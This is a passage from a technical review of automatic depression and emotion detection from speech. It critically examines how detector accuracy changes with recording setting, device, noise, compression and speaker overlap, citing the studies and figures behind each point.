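| Hypomania | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Depression | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The depression detector trained on clinical calls scored 0.18 lower on personal calls, which was no better than chance. Training on personal calls recovered 0.10 of this. Taken at face value, a little over half of the loss came from training in the wrong setting, and the rest came from personal calls being harder or having worse labels. Karam and colleagues suggest that the vocal signs of depression in the clinical calls may be tied to being asked about depressed mood. If so, an interview affects the voice as well as the length and wording of the answers.

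These averages are fragile, because only four people contributed to the depression results and three to the hypomania results. One of the three had an AUC of 1.00 on clinical calls, based on one call in a normal mood and three in hypomania. Without that person, the hypomania averages would be 0.73, 0.66 and 0.58. The loss would shrink to 0.07, and training on personal calls would make the detector worse.

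The pilot also gives a reason to doubt labels borrowed from a rating on another day. Detectors trained and tested on personal calls from the day before or after the rating had AUCs of only 0.53 for hypomania and 0.52 for depression. These calls were as informal as those made on the day of the rating, so the setting can't explain the lower scores. The rating may not be accurate even a day earlier or later, although with so few people the drop could also be due to chance.

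### Emotion in everyday calls

Emotion words carried over best between settings in the comparison by Matton and colleagues, and several PRIORI studies have used emotion as an intermediate step in estimating mood. For *The PRIORI Emotion Dataset*, Khorram, Jaiswal and colleagues (2018) had listeners rate 13,611 short stretches of speech from 12 patients, most of them from personal calls. The listeners rated how activated each one sounded and how positive it sounded (its valence), while trying to ignore the words. A neural network's estimates for people it had not been trained on correlated at 0.71 with the activation ratings and 0.41 with the valence ratings.

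Khorram and colleagues then applied the network to the clinical calls. For most patients, speech sounded less activated and less positive when their depression ratings were higher. The link was usually weak. For activation, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.04 in ten of the 12 patients, but −0.57 and −0.80 in the other two. This analysis used no personal calls, so it doesn't establish that emotion in everyday conversation changes with mood.

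In *When to Intervene*, Gideon, Matton and colleagues (2019) tested the link in both settings. Clinicians who reviewed patients' records usually recommended a change of treatment when symptoms were high for that patient, so the researchers set out to detect unusual mood instead of a fixed level of severity. They kept a running average of each person's ratings and counted a new rating as abnormal if it was more than two standard deviations above that average. They counted ratings less than one standard deviation above the average as typical and left those in between out of the test. A parameter called the half-life determined how quickly old ratings lost weight in the average.

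The gap between the settings was much smaller than in the earlier comparison. Using emotion estimates and transcript features together, the detector's best unweighted accuracy was 70% in clinical calls and 68% in personal calls. The two kinds of feature behaved differently across the eight half-lives:

| Features | Clinical calls | Personal calls |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 61–68% | 55–66% |
| Emotion | 49–61% | 51–63% |

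The transcript features did worse in personal calls at seven of the eight half-lives and equally well in both settings at the remaining one. The emotion features did about equally well in both settings, but worse than the transcript features throughout.

Several differences could explain why the results for personal calls were nearly as good as those for clinical calls this time. Gideon and colleagues didn't use the frequencies of individual words, which had favoured the clinical calls. Their network also adjusted to each person as recordings accumulated, and leaving out the middle range made the task easier. The best scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the half-life after seeing the test results. Fewer people had enough personal calls, so the two groups of speakers only partly overlapped.

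A later version of the app does not depend on phone calls. Mower Provost, Sperry and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion Recognition in the Real World*, recorded 30 seconds of surrounding sound every 15 minutes on the phones of 20 people. Software picked out the participant's voice, estimated its emotion and deleted the audio. Participants also rated their own emotions five times a day for one week a month. The researchers fitted a model to the clinicians' depression ratings and obtained these correlations:

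| Emotion measures in the model | Correlation with rated depression |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the voice | 0.41 |
| Reported by the participant | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.74 |

These figures describe how closely the model fitted data it had already seen. The voice model had ten inputs and only 68 ratings to fit. In an ordinary regression, ten columns of random numbers would typically reach a correlation of nearly 0.4, so the result for voice alone is no evidence of a link. The evidence is somewhat better for participants' daily ratings of their own depression. With about 600 days of data, the voice measures reached a correlation of 0.29, compared with roughly 0.13 for random numbers, although days from the same person are not independent.

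The average emotion estimated from the voice was also unrelated to the average that participants reported, with correlations of about 0 for valence and −0.10 for activation. Mower Provost and colleagues had expected a poor match because the software was trained on listeners' impressions.

### Psychiatrist, chatbot and reading aloud

In Beijing, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, recorded 152 patients with depression and 118 healthy volunteers in three settings. A psychiatrist conducted a structured diagnostic interview, a chatbot asked about the symptoms on the Hamilton scale, and each participant read a neutral passage aloud. The researchers trained and tested separate detectors for each setting, using speech embeddings or the 88 eGeMAPS features:

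| | Speech, depressed | Speech, healthy | Accuracy, embeddings | Accuracy, eGeMAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric interview | 243 s | 72 s | 91.5% | 77.6% |
| Chatbot | 303 s | 103 s | 94.1% | 79.2% |
| Reading | 53 s | 60 s | 84.1% | 72.4% |

The pattern in the PRIORI interviews is stronger here. Depressed people spoke more than three times as long as healthy people in the interview and almost three times as long with the chatbot. On the reading task, where nobody asked about symptoms, they spoke for slightly less time because some got tired and stopped early.

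The detectors were not given these lengths directly. They classified five ten-second clips per person and took a majority vote. But the interview's structure could still affect the clips, because the researchers cut out the psychiatrist's voice. Ten seconds from a healthy person might join several brief answers, while ten seconds from a patient might come from one long description. Embeddings can also capture some information about the words, but this is unlikely to fully explain why reading did worse, since reading also came last with all three sets of hand-designed acoustic features, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

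The difference between the results for the psychiatrist and the chatbot is small enough to be chance, but that isn't evidence that the setting makes no difference. Both asked about symptoms of depression. The psychiatric interview also helped to establish the diagnosis, so its label has the same circularity as the Hamilton scores in PRIORI. The reading task avoids this problem, and its 84.1% is the best indication of how well depression can be detected from the voice when everyone says the same words, although it comes from a sharp contrast between patients and volunteers without symptoms. Chen and colleagues didn't test a detector from one setting on another, so their results can't show whether a detector trained on chatbot conversations would work on any other kind of speech.

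### Telling people how to speak

A setting also includes what the researchers tell people to do. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024) varied only this in *Optimizing Speech Elicitation Tasks for Machine Learning-Based Depression Assessment*. They recruited 144 people in Germany, a third with major depression, a third with milder symptoms and a third who had never been depressed. After a procedure that lowered their mood, all participants read aloud statements that contradict depressive thoughts, such as one about being appreciated by others. A randomly chosen half received instructions and feedback on sounding as convincing as possible through loudness, emphasis and intensity. The rest received only general encouragement.

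Each person took part in one condition, so this was not a comparison of the same people. Random assignment serves a similar purpose by making the groups alike on average. The researchers trained separate detectors for each condition to identify people with major depression. Their balanced accuracy (another name for unweighted accuracy) was:

| Features | Told to sound convincing | Not told |
|---|---|---|
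| Speech rhythm | 65% | 36% |
| eGeMAPS | 72% | 60% |
| wav2vec 2.0 embeddings | 76% | 61% |

Bauer and colleagues argue that the instruction tests what people can do at their best. Someone without depression can recover from a low mood and sound convinced, but a depressed person finds this harder, so the instruction widens the difference between their voices. The detectors improved mainly in sensitivity. With embeddings, sensitivity (the share of depressed people correctly identified) rose from 46% to 69%, while specificity (the share of others correctly identified) rose only from 75% to 82%.

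The largest contrast, 65% against 36%, is the least informative, because the rhythm detector identified no depressed people without the instruction and so had learned nothing useful. The gains of 12 and 15 points for the other features are a better guide, but they are imprecise because an even split would leave only 24 people with major depression in each condition. The diagnoses were also 30 days old on average, although this applied to both groups.

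If a few sentences of instruction can change accuracy this much with the same script and procedure, two corpora that both contain "read speech" may differ more than their descriptions suggest. A detector trained on people who are trying to sound convincing might do badly on people who aren't, but Bauer and colleagues did not train a detector on one condition and test it on the other.

### A change of interviewer inside E-DAIC

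E-DAIC contains a smaller change of setting. Its official test set has only automatic interviews, while the rest of the corpus also includes interviews run by hidden human operators. Ringeval and colleagues, who introduced the split, describe the test set this way, as do Tang and colleagues and *HiMA-MDD* (2026). Only the 86 interviews added to the original 189 are automatic, although Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, call the interviewer in E-DAIC fully automatic. The test set contains 56 of the 86, which leaves 30 among the 219 interviews for training and development, so a detector learns mostly from interviews that hidden operators ran.

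Ringeval and colleagues concluded that depression seems harder to detect when the interviewer is automatic. The CCC of their combined detector fell from 0.336 on the development set to 0.111 on the test set. However, a detector of the same design can lose as much without any change of interviewer. In another task in the same competition, people told personal stories to a camera under a single protocol, and the CCC of a combined detector of their mood fell from 0.464 to 0.236. Researchers tune detectors on the development set, so some decline on new people is normal.

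Watawana and colleagues reported equally ambiguous results. They trained two kinds of text model on the participants' words alone, though models given only the interviewer's words often did as well. One, Longformer, dropped from a macro-F1 of 0.67 on E-DAIC's development set to 0.40 on its test set. On the original DAIC-WOZ, where operators ran every interview, it dropped only from 0.71 to 0.68. The larger drop on E-DAIC is consistent with an effect of the automatic interviewer. But the other model, a network that links words to the interviews they occur in, fell from 0.85 to 0.59 on DAIC-WOZ, where the type of interviewer never changed.

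The automatic Ellie could still weaken the link between symptoms and the length of the interview. A human operator can ask for more when an answer suggests a problem, as the clinicians in PRIORI did, whereas the automatic version relies on how long the person has spoken. To test this, researchers would have to interview the same people with both versions of Ellie or assign people to a version at random.

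## Experiments on microphones, phones, rooms and compression

Nobody says the same thing in exactly the same way twice, so to isolate the effect of the recording itself, researchers capture one utterance on several devices at once or digitally add noise, echo or compression to a finished recording. The speaker, words and emotion are then identical in every version.

### From the mouth to the file

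In open space, doubling the distance between speaker and microphone lowers the sound level by about 6 decibels (dB), so a phone 60 centimetres away receives speech roughly 10 dB weaker than a microphone 20 centimetres away. A detector that treats a quiet voice as a sign of depression can't distinguish a quiet speaker from a distant one. Background noise also makes up a larger share of the recording when the speaker is far away. It adds small irregularities to each cycle of the voice, which software measures as jitter and shimmer. *Voice analytics in the wild* (Busquet, Efthymiou and Hildebrand, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which moving a microphone from 4 centimetres to 1 metre away significantly increased such measures. Nobody controlled the distance at the clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg, so shimmer could have differed between them for this reason.

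Speech reflected off walls reaches the microphone slightly after the direct sound. These echoes, called reverberation, continue into pauses and blur the boundaries between syllables, so pauses look shorter and the rhythm less distinct. The problem grows with the distance between speaker and microphone, because the direct sound weakens while the echoes stay about as strong.

Microphones are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, which changes the measured spectrum. This affects mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a widely used set of numbers that describes the spectrum's broad shape. If the sound is too strong for the microphone or its electronics, they cut off the peaks of the wave. This clipping distorts loudness and adds frequencies that were not in the voice.

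A phone's software may alter the signal further. Automatic gain control turns quiet speech up and loud speech down, which shrinks the differences in loudness between people and between moments. Noise suppression removes sound that the software classifies as background, which can include breaths and the soft ends of words. Lossy compression formats such as MP3 discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice but that a detector may have learned to use.

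### One utterance on five devices

Busquet and colleagues seated 30 people at a desk and recorded them on five devices at once. Each person said "I go to the bar" and "I drink a beer" in a neutral, a happy and a sad voice, once with headphones on and once with the headphones around their neck. This produced 360 utterances and 1,800 recordings, with these averages:

| Device | Distance | Loudness | Pitch |
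|---|---|---|---|
| Studio microphone | 60 cm | 57.7 dB | 169 Hz |
| Laptop | 60 cm | 46.9 dB | 168 Hz |
| Phone | 60 cm | 52.9 dB | 181 Hz |
| Headset microphone | 15–20 cm | 59.7 dB | 171 Hz |
| Clip-on microphone | 15–20 cm | 63.7 dB | 171 Hz |

Loudness varied by almost 17 dB between devices. Distance explains only part of this, since the laptop and the studio microphone were equally far away and still differed by 11 dB.

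Pitch measurements were nearly the same on every device except the phone, where the error differed between men and women. Men averaged 141 Hz on the phone and 121 Hz on the studio microphone, while women's averages differed by only about 2 Hz. Subtracting 20 Hz from every phone measurement would therefore make the women's values less accurate. Busquet and colleagues suggest that the phone filters out low frequencies, which include the fundamental frequency of men's voices.

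Despite these differences, measurements from different devices were highly correlated, at 0.94 on average for pitch and 0.84 for loudness. Earlier studies often reported only such correlations, which can make devices look interchangeable. But a correlation ignores any constant difference between two devices. A detector with a fixed cut-off does not ignore it, as the averages for sad and happy speech show:

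| Device | Sad | Happy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio microphone | 55.9 dB | 59.7 dB | 3.8 dB |
| Laptop | 45.1 dB | 48.9 dB | 3.8 dB |
| Clip-on microphone | 62.7 dB | 64.5 dB | 1.8 dB |

Suppose a detector uses only loudness, with a cut-off of 57.8 dB, halfway between the happy and sad averages on the studio microphone. On the laptop, even the average happy utterance is 9 dB below the cut-off, so the detector would label most utterances sad. A lower cut-off would fix this, because the gap between happy and sad is as wide as on the studio microphone. On the clip-on microphone, the detector would label most utterances happy. The gap there is only half as wide, and changing the cut-off can't restore it.

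The researchers also trained a separate emotion detector for each device, using mainly pitch, loudness and small irregularities in both. On new speakers, accuracy was 51.4% with the studio microphone, 46.2% with the clip-on and 45.9% with the phone, compared with 33% for guessing. The gap between the studio microphone and the phone is about 20 of the 360 utterances, so some of it may be chance. Accuracy in distinguishing men from women fell from 96.8% to 86.8% on the phone, which is consistent with the phone recordings giving pitch measurements that were too high for men.

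The researchers tested each detector on the device it was trained on, so these gaps don't show how much accuracy a detector loses when the device changes. That loss would probably be larger, given the offsets in loudness. Busquet and colleagues showed that a model can learn to convert loudness readings from the two close microphones into studio readings quite accurately, but they trained it on recordings of the same utterances on both kinds of device, which a screening service would rarely have.

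### Depression and mood on different phones

The first studies of how phones affect depression and mood detectors date from 2018 or earlier. *Differential performance of automatic speech-based depression classification across smartphones* (Stasak and Epps, 2017) compared phones directly. *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions* (Huang, Epps and colleagues, 2018) tested detectors on short recordings from 887 people. The recordings came from phones by 28 manufacturers and included background noise from offices, restaurants and televisions.

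Huang and colleagues kept only audio that very clearly contained speech, and rescaled the features to reduce differences between phones. With both steps, F1 scores were comparable to or better than those from long, clean recordings from a single environment. Rescaling by phone manufacturer, gender or speaking task also seemed to work better than building a separate detector for each group.

That success was on a mixture of phones already included in the detector's training data. *Test-Time Training for Depression Detection* (Dumpala, Sastry and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same study, Huang and colleagues' detectors did significantly worse when trained on one set of phones and tested on another.

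Gideon, Mower Provost and McInnis, in *Mood State Prediction From Speech Of Varying Acoustic Quality*, analysed clinical calls from PRIORI, the bipolar disorder project, made on two models of phone. Eighteen participants had a Samsung Galaxy S3 and 17 had its successor but one, the S5. Calls on the S3 had over 100 times as much clipping, were more than six times as loud, and had a signal-to-noise ratio 3.9 dB lower. Detectors based on the rhythm of speech tried to tell mania and depression from a normal mood in people they had not been trained on, with these AUCs:

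| Correction | Mania | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rebuilding clipped peaks | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Rescaling features for each person | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Telling the detector which phone was used | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Telling it the phone, with the best preprocessing | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Rebuilding the clipped peaks helped detect mania but hardly helped detect depression. On the S5, manic calls had significantly more clipping than depressed ones, perhaps because people speak more loudly when manic. If so, clipping would help identify mania even though it distorts the recording, and what it indicates about mood would depend on the phone.

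Rescaling by person is harder to interpret because it removes any constant difference between people, such as a naturally slow way of speaking, as well as any constant effect of the phone. The gain of 0.11 for depression may therefore have little to do with phones. Without any correction, the AUC for depression was slightly higher on the S3 (0.66) than on the S5 (0.62). For mania it was 0.52 on the S3 and 0.78 on the S5, but only three people contributed to the S5 result. Different people used the two phones, so these differences can't be attributed to the phones alone. Gideon and colleagues did not report results from training on one phone and testing on the other.

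Leaving the silences in the recordings affected the results as much as any correction did. With the silences included and no repair of the sound, the AUC rose to 0.74 for mania and 0.77 for depression. The researchers suspect that the rhythm features had captured the structure of the clinical interview, with its gaps while the clinician spoke. A detector that seems to work well with poor phones may simply be using a cue that personal calls lack.

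More recent work uses much more data but controls the phones less. Lu, Harati and colleagues (2024), at the company Ellipsis Health, trained two depression detectors, one on sound and one on words, on 11,000 people's conversations with an application. Recording quality varied with people's devices and software. Both detectors had an AUC of about 0.80 or more on new speakers, and performance was mostly stable across subsets of the data. This is good evidence that a detector can work across varied devices when it is trained on a similar variety. It is weaker evidence that a detector would work on a new device or application, because the test recordings came from the same application as the training recordings.

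### Compression

Oreskovic, Kaufman and Fossat (2024), in *Impact of Audio Data Compression on Feature Extraction for Vocal Biomarker Detection*, used 17,298 uncompressed phone recordings of 505 people in India saying the same English sentence. They converted the recordings to MP3, M4A and WMA with three free programs, at 128 and 320 kilobits per second, and compared each acoustic feature before and after conversion.

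Only 134 of the 756 comparisons showed no significant change. Measures of the voice, such as pitch, were more stable than MFCCs. Average pitch, its variability and one measure of jitter showed no significant change in several of the conversions, whereas average loudness changed in all of them. Two of the programs accounted for 67 and 59 of the unchanged comparisons, and the third, WonderShare, for only eight. WonderShare also made MP3 files about a third the size of the others at the same nominal bitrate, so the file format and bitrate aren't enough to tell how much detail is missing.

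The researchers report whether features changed, not whether detectors became less accurate, so these results don't show that compression harms detectors. With thousands of pairs of recordings, a statistical test can detect a change too small to affect a detector's decision. But the bitrates tested were high, and mobile calls typically use less than a quarter of the lower one, so they could alter features much more.

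A newer type of compression uses one neural network to turn speech into a compact code and another to rebuild it. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) tested several such systems with everyday noise, white noise and reverberation. Some were much more vulnerable than others, and systems that reproduced clean speech well were not always robust to noise. One system, FreqCodec, sometimes preserved information about emotion better than another with a higher bitrate.

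### Added noise and echo

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, at 5 dB the speech is about three times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech. Researchers measure or simulate how a room responds to a test sound, then apply that response to clean speech to add echo.

In an early test, *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech* (Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg, 2016) found that depression detectors trained on clean speech using MFCCs performed dramatically worse with either noise or reverberation. Performance dropped far less with features designed to resist noise. Detection also seemed more robust for spontaneous speech than for reading aloud.

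Speech embeddings have not removed the problem. Dumpala and colleagues trained detectors on clean recordings of 417 people talking about their recent experiences, and tested them on 142 others with noise added at 5 dB. Some of the macro-F1 scores were:

| Added to the test speech | eGeMAPS | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.709 |
| Traffic | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.572 |
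| Living room | 0.421 | 0.507 | 0.532 |
| Reverberation | 0.446 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| White noise | 0.351 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
| Babble (many voices) | 0.332 | 0.358 | 0.383 |

WavLM is another large pretrained speech model. Dumpala and colleagues describe such models as more robust than traditional features, but averaged over all seven kinds of interference they tried, macro-F1 fell by almost the same amount for both, 0.22 for eGeMAPS and 0.21 for WavLM. WavLM scored higher under interference mainly because it also scored higher without it. The difference is larger when the scores are compared with that of a detector that gives everyone the same answer, which would be about 0.33 here. WavLM kept a little under half of its advantage over that detector, and eGeMAPS kept about a quarter.

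The scores under babble are close to what that constant answer would get. The F1 for depressed people was 0 with eGeMAPS and 0.13 with WavLM, so the detectors called almost everyone healthy, whereas those that failed on a second corpus usually called everyone depressed. Added noise fills pauses and makes a recording louder and livelier, which might hide the quiet, halting speech associated with depression. A misplaced cut-off could also explain the low scores, and it can't be ruled out without an AUC.

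Emotion detectors sometimes handle noise much better. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 models on podcast speech and tested them with added city sounds as powerful as the speech (0 dB). The best model's unweighted accuracy on four emotions fell from 60.9% to 54.6%, so it kept more than four-fifths of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

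Several differences could explain why this loss is so much smaller. The podcasts came from many sources, so the model had probably already learned from some noisy recordings. The city sounds may also have interfered less than a crowd of voices. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also adapted most of each pretrained network to the task, whereas Dumpala and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained only a small network on top.

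Across the 43 models, accuracy in noise was almost unrelated to publication year or number of parameters. It was closely related to accuracy on clean speech, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Ten of the models performed at chance even on clean speech, which probably raises the correlation.

Emotion in acted speech can remain recognisable in stronger noise. *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee, 2025) lists a 2010 study that reached 87.5% accuracy on clean speech from the Berlin actors in EMO-DB and 71.1% at −10 dB. On a Danish acted corpus, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 54.9%. Clearly expressed emotions and a few fixed sentences may make such corpora unusually resistant to noise, so they are a poor guide to its effect on ordinary conversation.

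Only a few studies have examined how echo and noise affect emotion recognition, according to *Multi-Microphone Speech Emotion Recognition using the Hierarchical Token-semantic Audio Transformer Architecture* (2024). An experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement for Cocktail Party Speech Emotion Recognition*, helps to compare the effect of echo with that of other people talking. They mixed speech from IEMOCAP with noise, echo and a competing speaker, then used an array of microphones, also simulated, to remove some of the interference:

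| Processing | Unweighted accuracy, four emotions |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Echo reduced | 57.2% |
| Target speaker separated | 63.9% |
| Both | 66.2% |

Isolating the target speaker helped about three times as much as reducing the echo. Without processing, the emotion detector scored low because some of the emotional information was hard to recover from the mixture. A shift between clean training data and noisy test data does not explain the low score, because the researchers also trained the detector on speech with interference.

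### What added noise leaves out

In noisy places, people automatically speak louder and usually at a higher pitch, a response known as the Lombard effect. This change could itself mislead a detector, because a loud, high voice is also a sign of high arousal. Someone talking beside a busy road might sound agitated when calm, or less depressed than at home. Adding noise to a recording from a quiet room can't reproduce this effect, so experiments that rely on added noise could underestimate how much accuracy detectors lose in noisy places.

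Noise that researchers add to a finished recording also bypasses much of the recording chain. In a real call, the phone responds to noise by adjusting its gain and suppressing the noise while the person is speaking, which alters the voice itself.

Simulation can also exaggerate the loss, because strong noise may change the emotion that listeners hear, so that the original label no longer fits. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) therefore distinguishes noise that changes listeners' judgements from noise that doesn't, and warns that the choice of noises can change the conclusion about a detector's robustness. This problem matters less for depression, because adding noise to a recording doesn't change the speaker's diagnosis.

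In daily life, noise is related to where people are, whom they are with and how they feel. Researchers usually add noise to recordings at random, which removes this link. Real recordings would be better, but Chen and colleagues say that there is no public emotion recognition corpus of real conversations with overlapping speakers.

### Cameras

Cameras can distort facial measurements in similar ways. A low viewing angle changes the apparent distance between the eyebrows and eyes, poor light hides small movements, and at low resolution a slight smile may cover only a few pixels. Image noise can also make a still face seem to move between frames.

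There is much less experimental evidence for video than for sound. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe one audio-visual emotion detector from 2019 as sensitive to lighting and the position of the face, but give no scores for either. A test equivalent to that of Busquet and colleagues would involve filming the same expressions with several cameras at once, then varying the angle and light separately.

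Studies that add interference only to the sound can make video look more dependable than it is. Chen and colleagues degraded the sound but not the picture. Without any processing of the degraded sound, their detector was 74.1% accurate using both sound and video of the speaker's face, compared with 54.2% using sound alone. In a dim, crowded room, the picture would be degraded too.

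## Tests that vary the speakers

Even with the same microphone, room and script, two healthy people can differ more than healthy and depressed people do on average. In ANDROIDS, people with depression took 5.5 seconds longer on average to read the fable. The standard deviation was about ten seconds, so two healthy people picked at random would differ by about 11 seconds on average, if reading times follow a normal distribution. A detector trained on a small corpus can learn to associate individual speaking habits with depression, and then be less accurate on new people even if nothing else changes.

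*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable people's speaking habits are, using average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length. One of its corpora has 13,600 daily video diaries by 219 people who responded to the World Trade Center attacks. When the researchers split each person's diaries into two halves and averaged the features over each half, the halves correlated at about 0.98 across people. The same features correlated at most 0.15 with the severity of post-traumatic stress, and they hardly changed on days when a person's symptoms were worse than usual. In DAIC-WOZ, no feature's correlation with the PHQ-8 score exceeded 0.05.

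Some of the stability may come from the phones, since participants recorded the diaries on their own devices. Four features also can't represent everything in a voice. The diary results don't rule out a correlation of 0.20, a typical size in research on individual differences. But a detector that uses these features has far more information about who is speaking than about how that person feels.

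### Recognising the person

Without a subject-disjoint split, a detector can score well by recognising people from its training data, a problem called speaker leakage. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. They cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews with 189 people into 6,545 segments, set aside 38 people, and used half of those people's segments as the test set.

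They then trained each detector twice. The first time, all 5,117 training segments came from the other 151 people. The second time, they replaced 714 of those with the unused half of the test speakers' segments. The amount of training data and the test set stayed the same. The last column below shows how often the second version correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking. Random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

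| Detector | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, speakers also in training | Speaker recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, adapted to the task | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, adapted, all layers combined | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, left unchanged | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| XLS-R (a multilingual relative) with eGeMAPS, adapted | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |

Replacing 14% of the training data raised the first detector's accuracy by 39 points. Its 58.7% on new speakers is close to what it would score by always giving the same answer. That baseline appears to be 54.8%, since one version of the XLS-R detector scored exactly that in both conditions. The detector that could barely recognise speakers gained much less from the overlap. Adversarial training to hide the speaker's identity reduced the first detector's gap only from 39 points to 32.

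The detectors may have recognised the recording as well as the person. Each participant gave one interview, so segments from the same person also shared a microphone, a room and a conversation. Yeh and colleagues present the overlap as a model of repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic already has earlier recordings of a patient. But every segment from a person in DAIC-WOZ has the same label, so a detector that memorises the label in training can reuse it correctly in testing. If a returning patient had recovered, the memorised label would be wrong.

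*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* reports a similar comparison on two corpora, using logistic regression on WavLM embeddings. Allowing the same speakers in both the training and test data raised the AUC from 0.643 to 0.888 on E-DAIC and from 0.706 to 0.933 on MODMA. The paper attributes the increase to speaker identity. However, the three-second clips overlapped by half, so a random split could also put some of the same audio in both sets.

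### How often studies leak

In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, Danylenko and Unold (2025) examined 66 papers that estimated depression severity from DAIC-WOZ. At least six had speaker leakage. Another 16 described their methods too vaguely to check, so the share with leakage could be from 9% to 33%. The usual cause was cutting the interviews into clips and assigning the clips to training and test sets at random.

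Sha, Qualter and colleagues report a higher figure in *The Illusion of Detection*. They count 12 of 25 studies from an earlier review as leaking data or at high risk of it. Some of their evidence is indirect. They include two of the 12 because the training and validation error curves looked suspiciously similar.

Leakage can also make the finished detector worse. Danylenko and Unold trained networks to predict PHQ-8 scores, with and without leakage between the training data and the validation data used to decide when to stop training. They then tested both versions on people who were in neither set. For the network that used sound, the average errors in PHQ-8 points were:

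| | Validation data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers overlap | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| Speakers kept apart | 4.98 | 5.00 |

Predicting the average training score for everyone would give an error of 5.15 on the new people. The leaky version therefore looked much better in validation but did worse on the new people than this constant prediction. Training probably continued too long because memorising speakers kept lowering the validation error. Leakage made little difference for a network that used words, perhaps because a transcript reveals less than a voice about who is speaking.

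Testing a model on people who weren't in its training data reveals whether it has memorised the training speakers, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Sha and colleagues trained a network to detect loneliness from voices in a corpus with 163 loneliness ratings. After ten passes through the training data, the network correctly classified 89% of the lonely people and 90% of the others in that data. On new people, the figures were 24% and 65%, which is worse than guessing.

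### Younger and older speakers

A subject-disjoint test usually draws new people from the same population as the training data. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) also tested a different population, using two corpora from Ellipsis Health, the company where they worked. In both, people in the United States answered an app's questions about topics such as home life, then filled in the PHQ-8. The researchers trained a detector on automatic transcripts from the larger corpus, whose speakers averaged 30 years old. Its AUC was 0.828 on new speakers from that corpus and 0.761 on 161 people from a retirement community.

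The results by age help to separate the effect of age from that of the second corpus (the number of test sessions is in brackets):

| Age | Younger corpus | Retirement community |
|---|---|---|
| 46–65 | 0.813 (288) | 0.782 (289) |
| Over 65 | 0.733 (23) | 0.688 (328) |

For people aged 46 to 65, changing the corpus lowered the AUC by 0.03. Within the retirement community, the AUC was 0.09 lower for people over 65 than for those aged 46 to 65. Age therefore seems to matter more than the other differences between the corpora, although both estimates are imprecise because many of the older people contributed several sessions. The age gap could come from how older people talk about depression or from more transcription errors in their speech.

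Rutowski and colleagues also report that the loss nearly disappears for the 119 older people who stayed on one side of the PHQ-8 cut-off in every session. The AUC was 0.82 for them and 0.61 for the 42 who crossed it. This comparison understates the loss, because people who cross the cut-off are harder to classify and the researchers removed them only from the older group. The younger test speakers had one session each, so nobody knows which of them would have crossed it later. The low AUC for people who crossed the cut-off suggests that the detector is better at finding people who are usually depressed than at following changes in mood.

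The results for voice are less clear. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models*, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) tested a voice detector and a text detector on people from the retirement community. Performance was lower than on younger speakers, but the paper shows the AUCs only in a graph. The older speakers also used different devices, which would probably affect a voice detector more than a text detector.

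*Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (Jeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect trouble with older voices. It uses recordings of 89 Koreans with mild cognitive impairment, aged 78 on average, who read a passage once a year for up to three years. Depression detectors trained and tested on these recordings had an unweighted accuracy of 51% with pitch features, no better than guessing, and 75% with features of the formants (the resonances of the throat and mouth, which change with tongue position).

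Cognitive decline can also resemble depression in speech. Speech timing was related to depression after Jeon and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the relation was no longer significant once they also adjusted for scores on a cognitive test. A detector that relies on slow speech might therefore flag people whose memory is failing as depressed. Jeon and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on younger adults may fail in this group, but they didn't test one. Their study also had no younger adults or cognitively healthy older adults for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the pattern is due to age.

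### Sex and ethnic group

Physical differences between men and women affect most acoustic features. Women generally have shorter vocal folds and a shorter vocal tract, which raise pitch and formants. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, found significant differences between demographic groups in both the acoustic features and the labels for anxiety and depression. The detectors only partly reproduced the differences in the labels. Removing all trace of sex from the features could therefore also hide a real difference in depression rates.

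The largest comparison of groups comes from Lu, Harati and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening*. They calculated the AUC of their voice and text detectors separately for each group of new speakers in the younger Ellipsis Health corpus:

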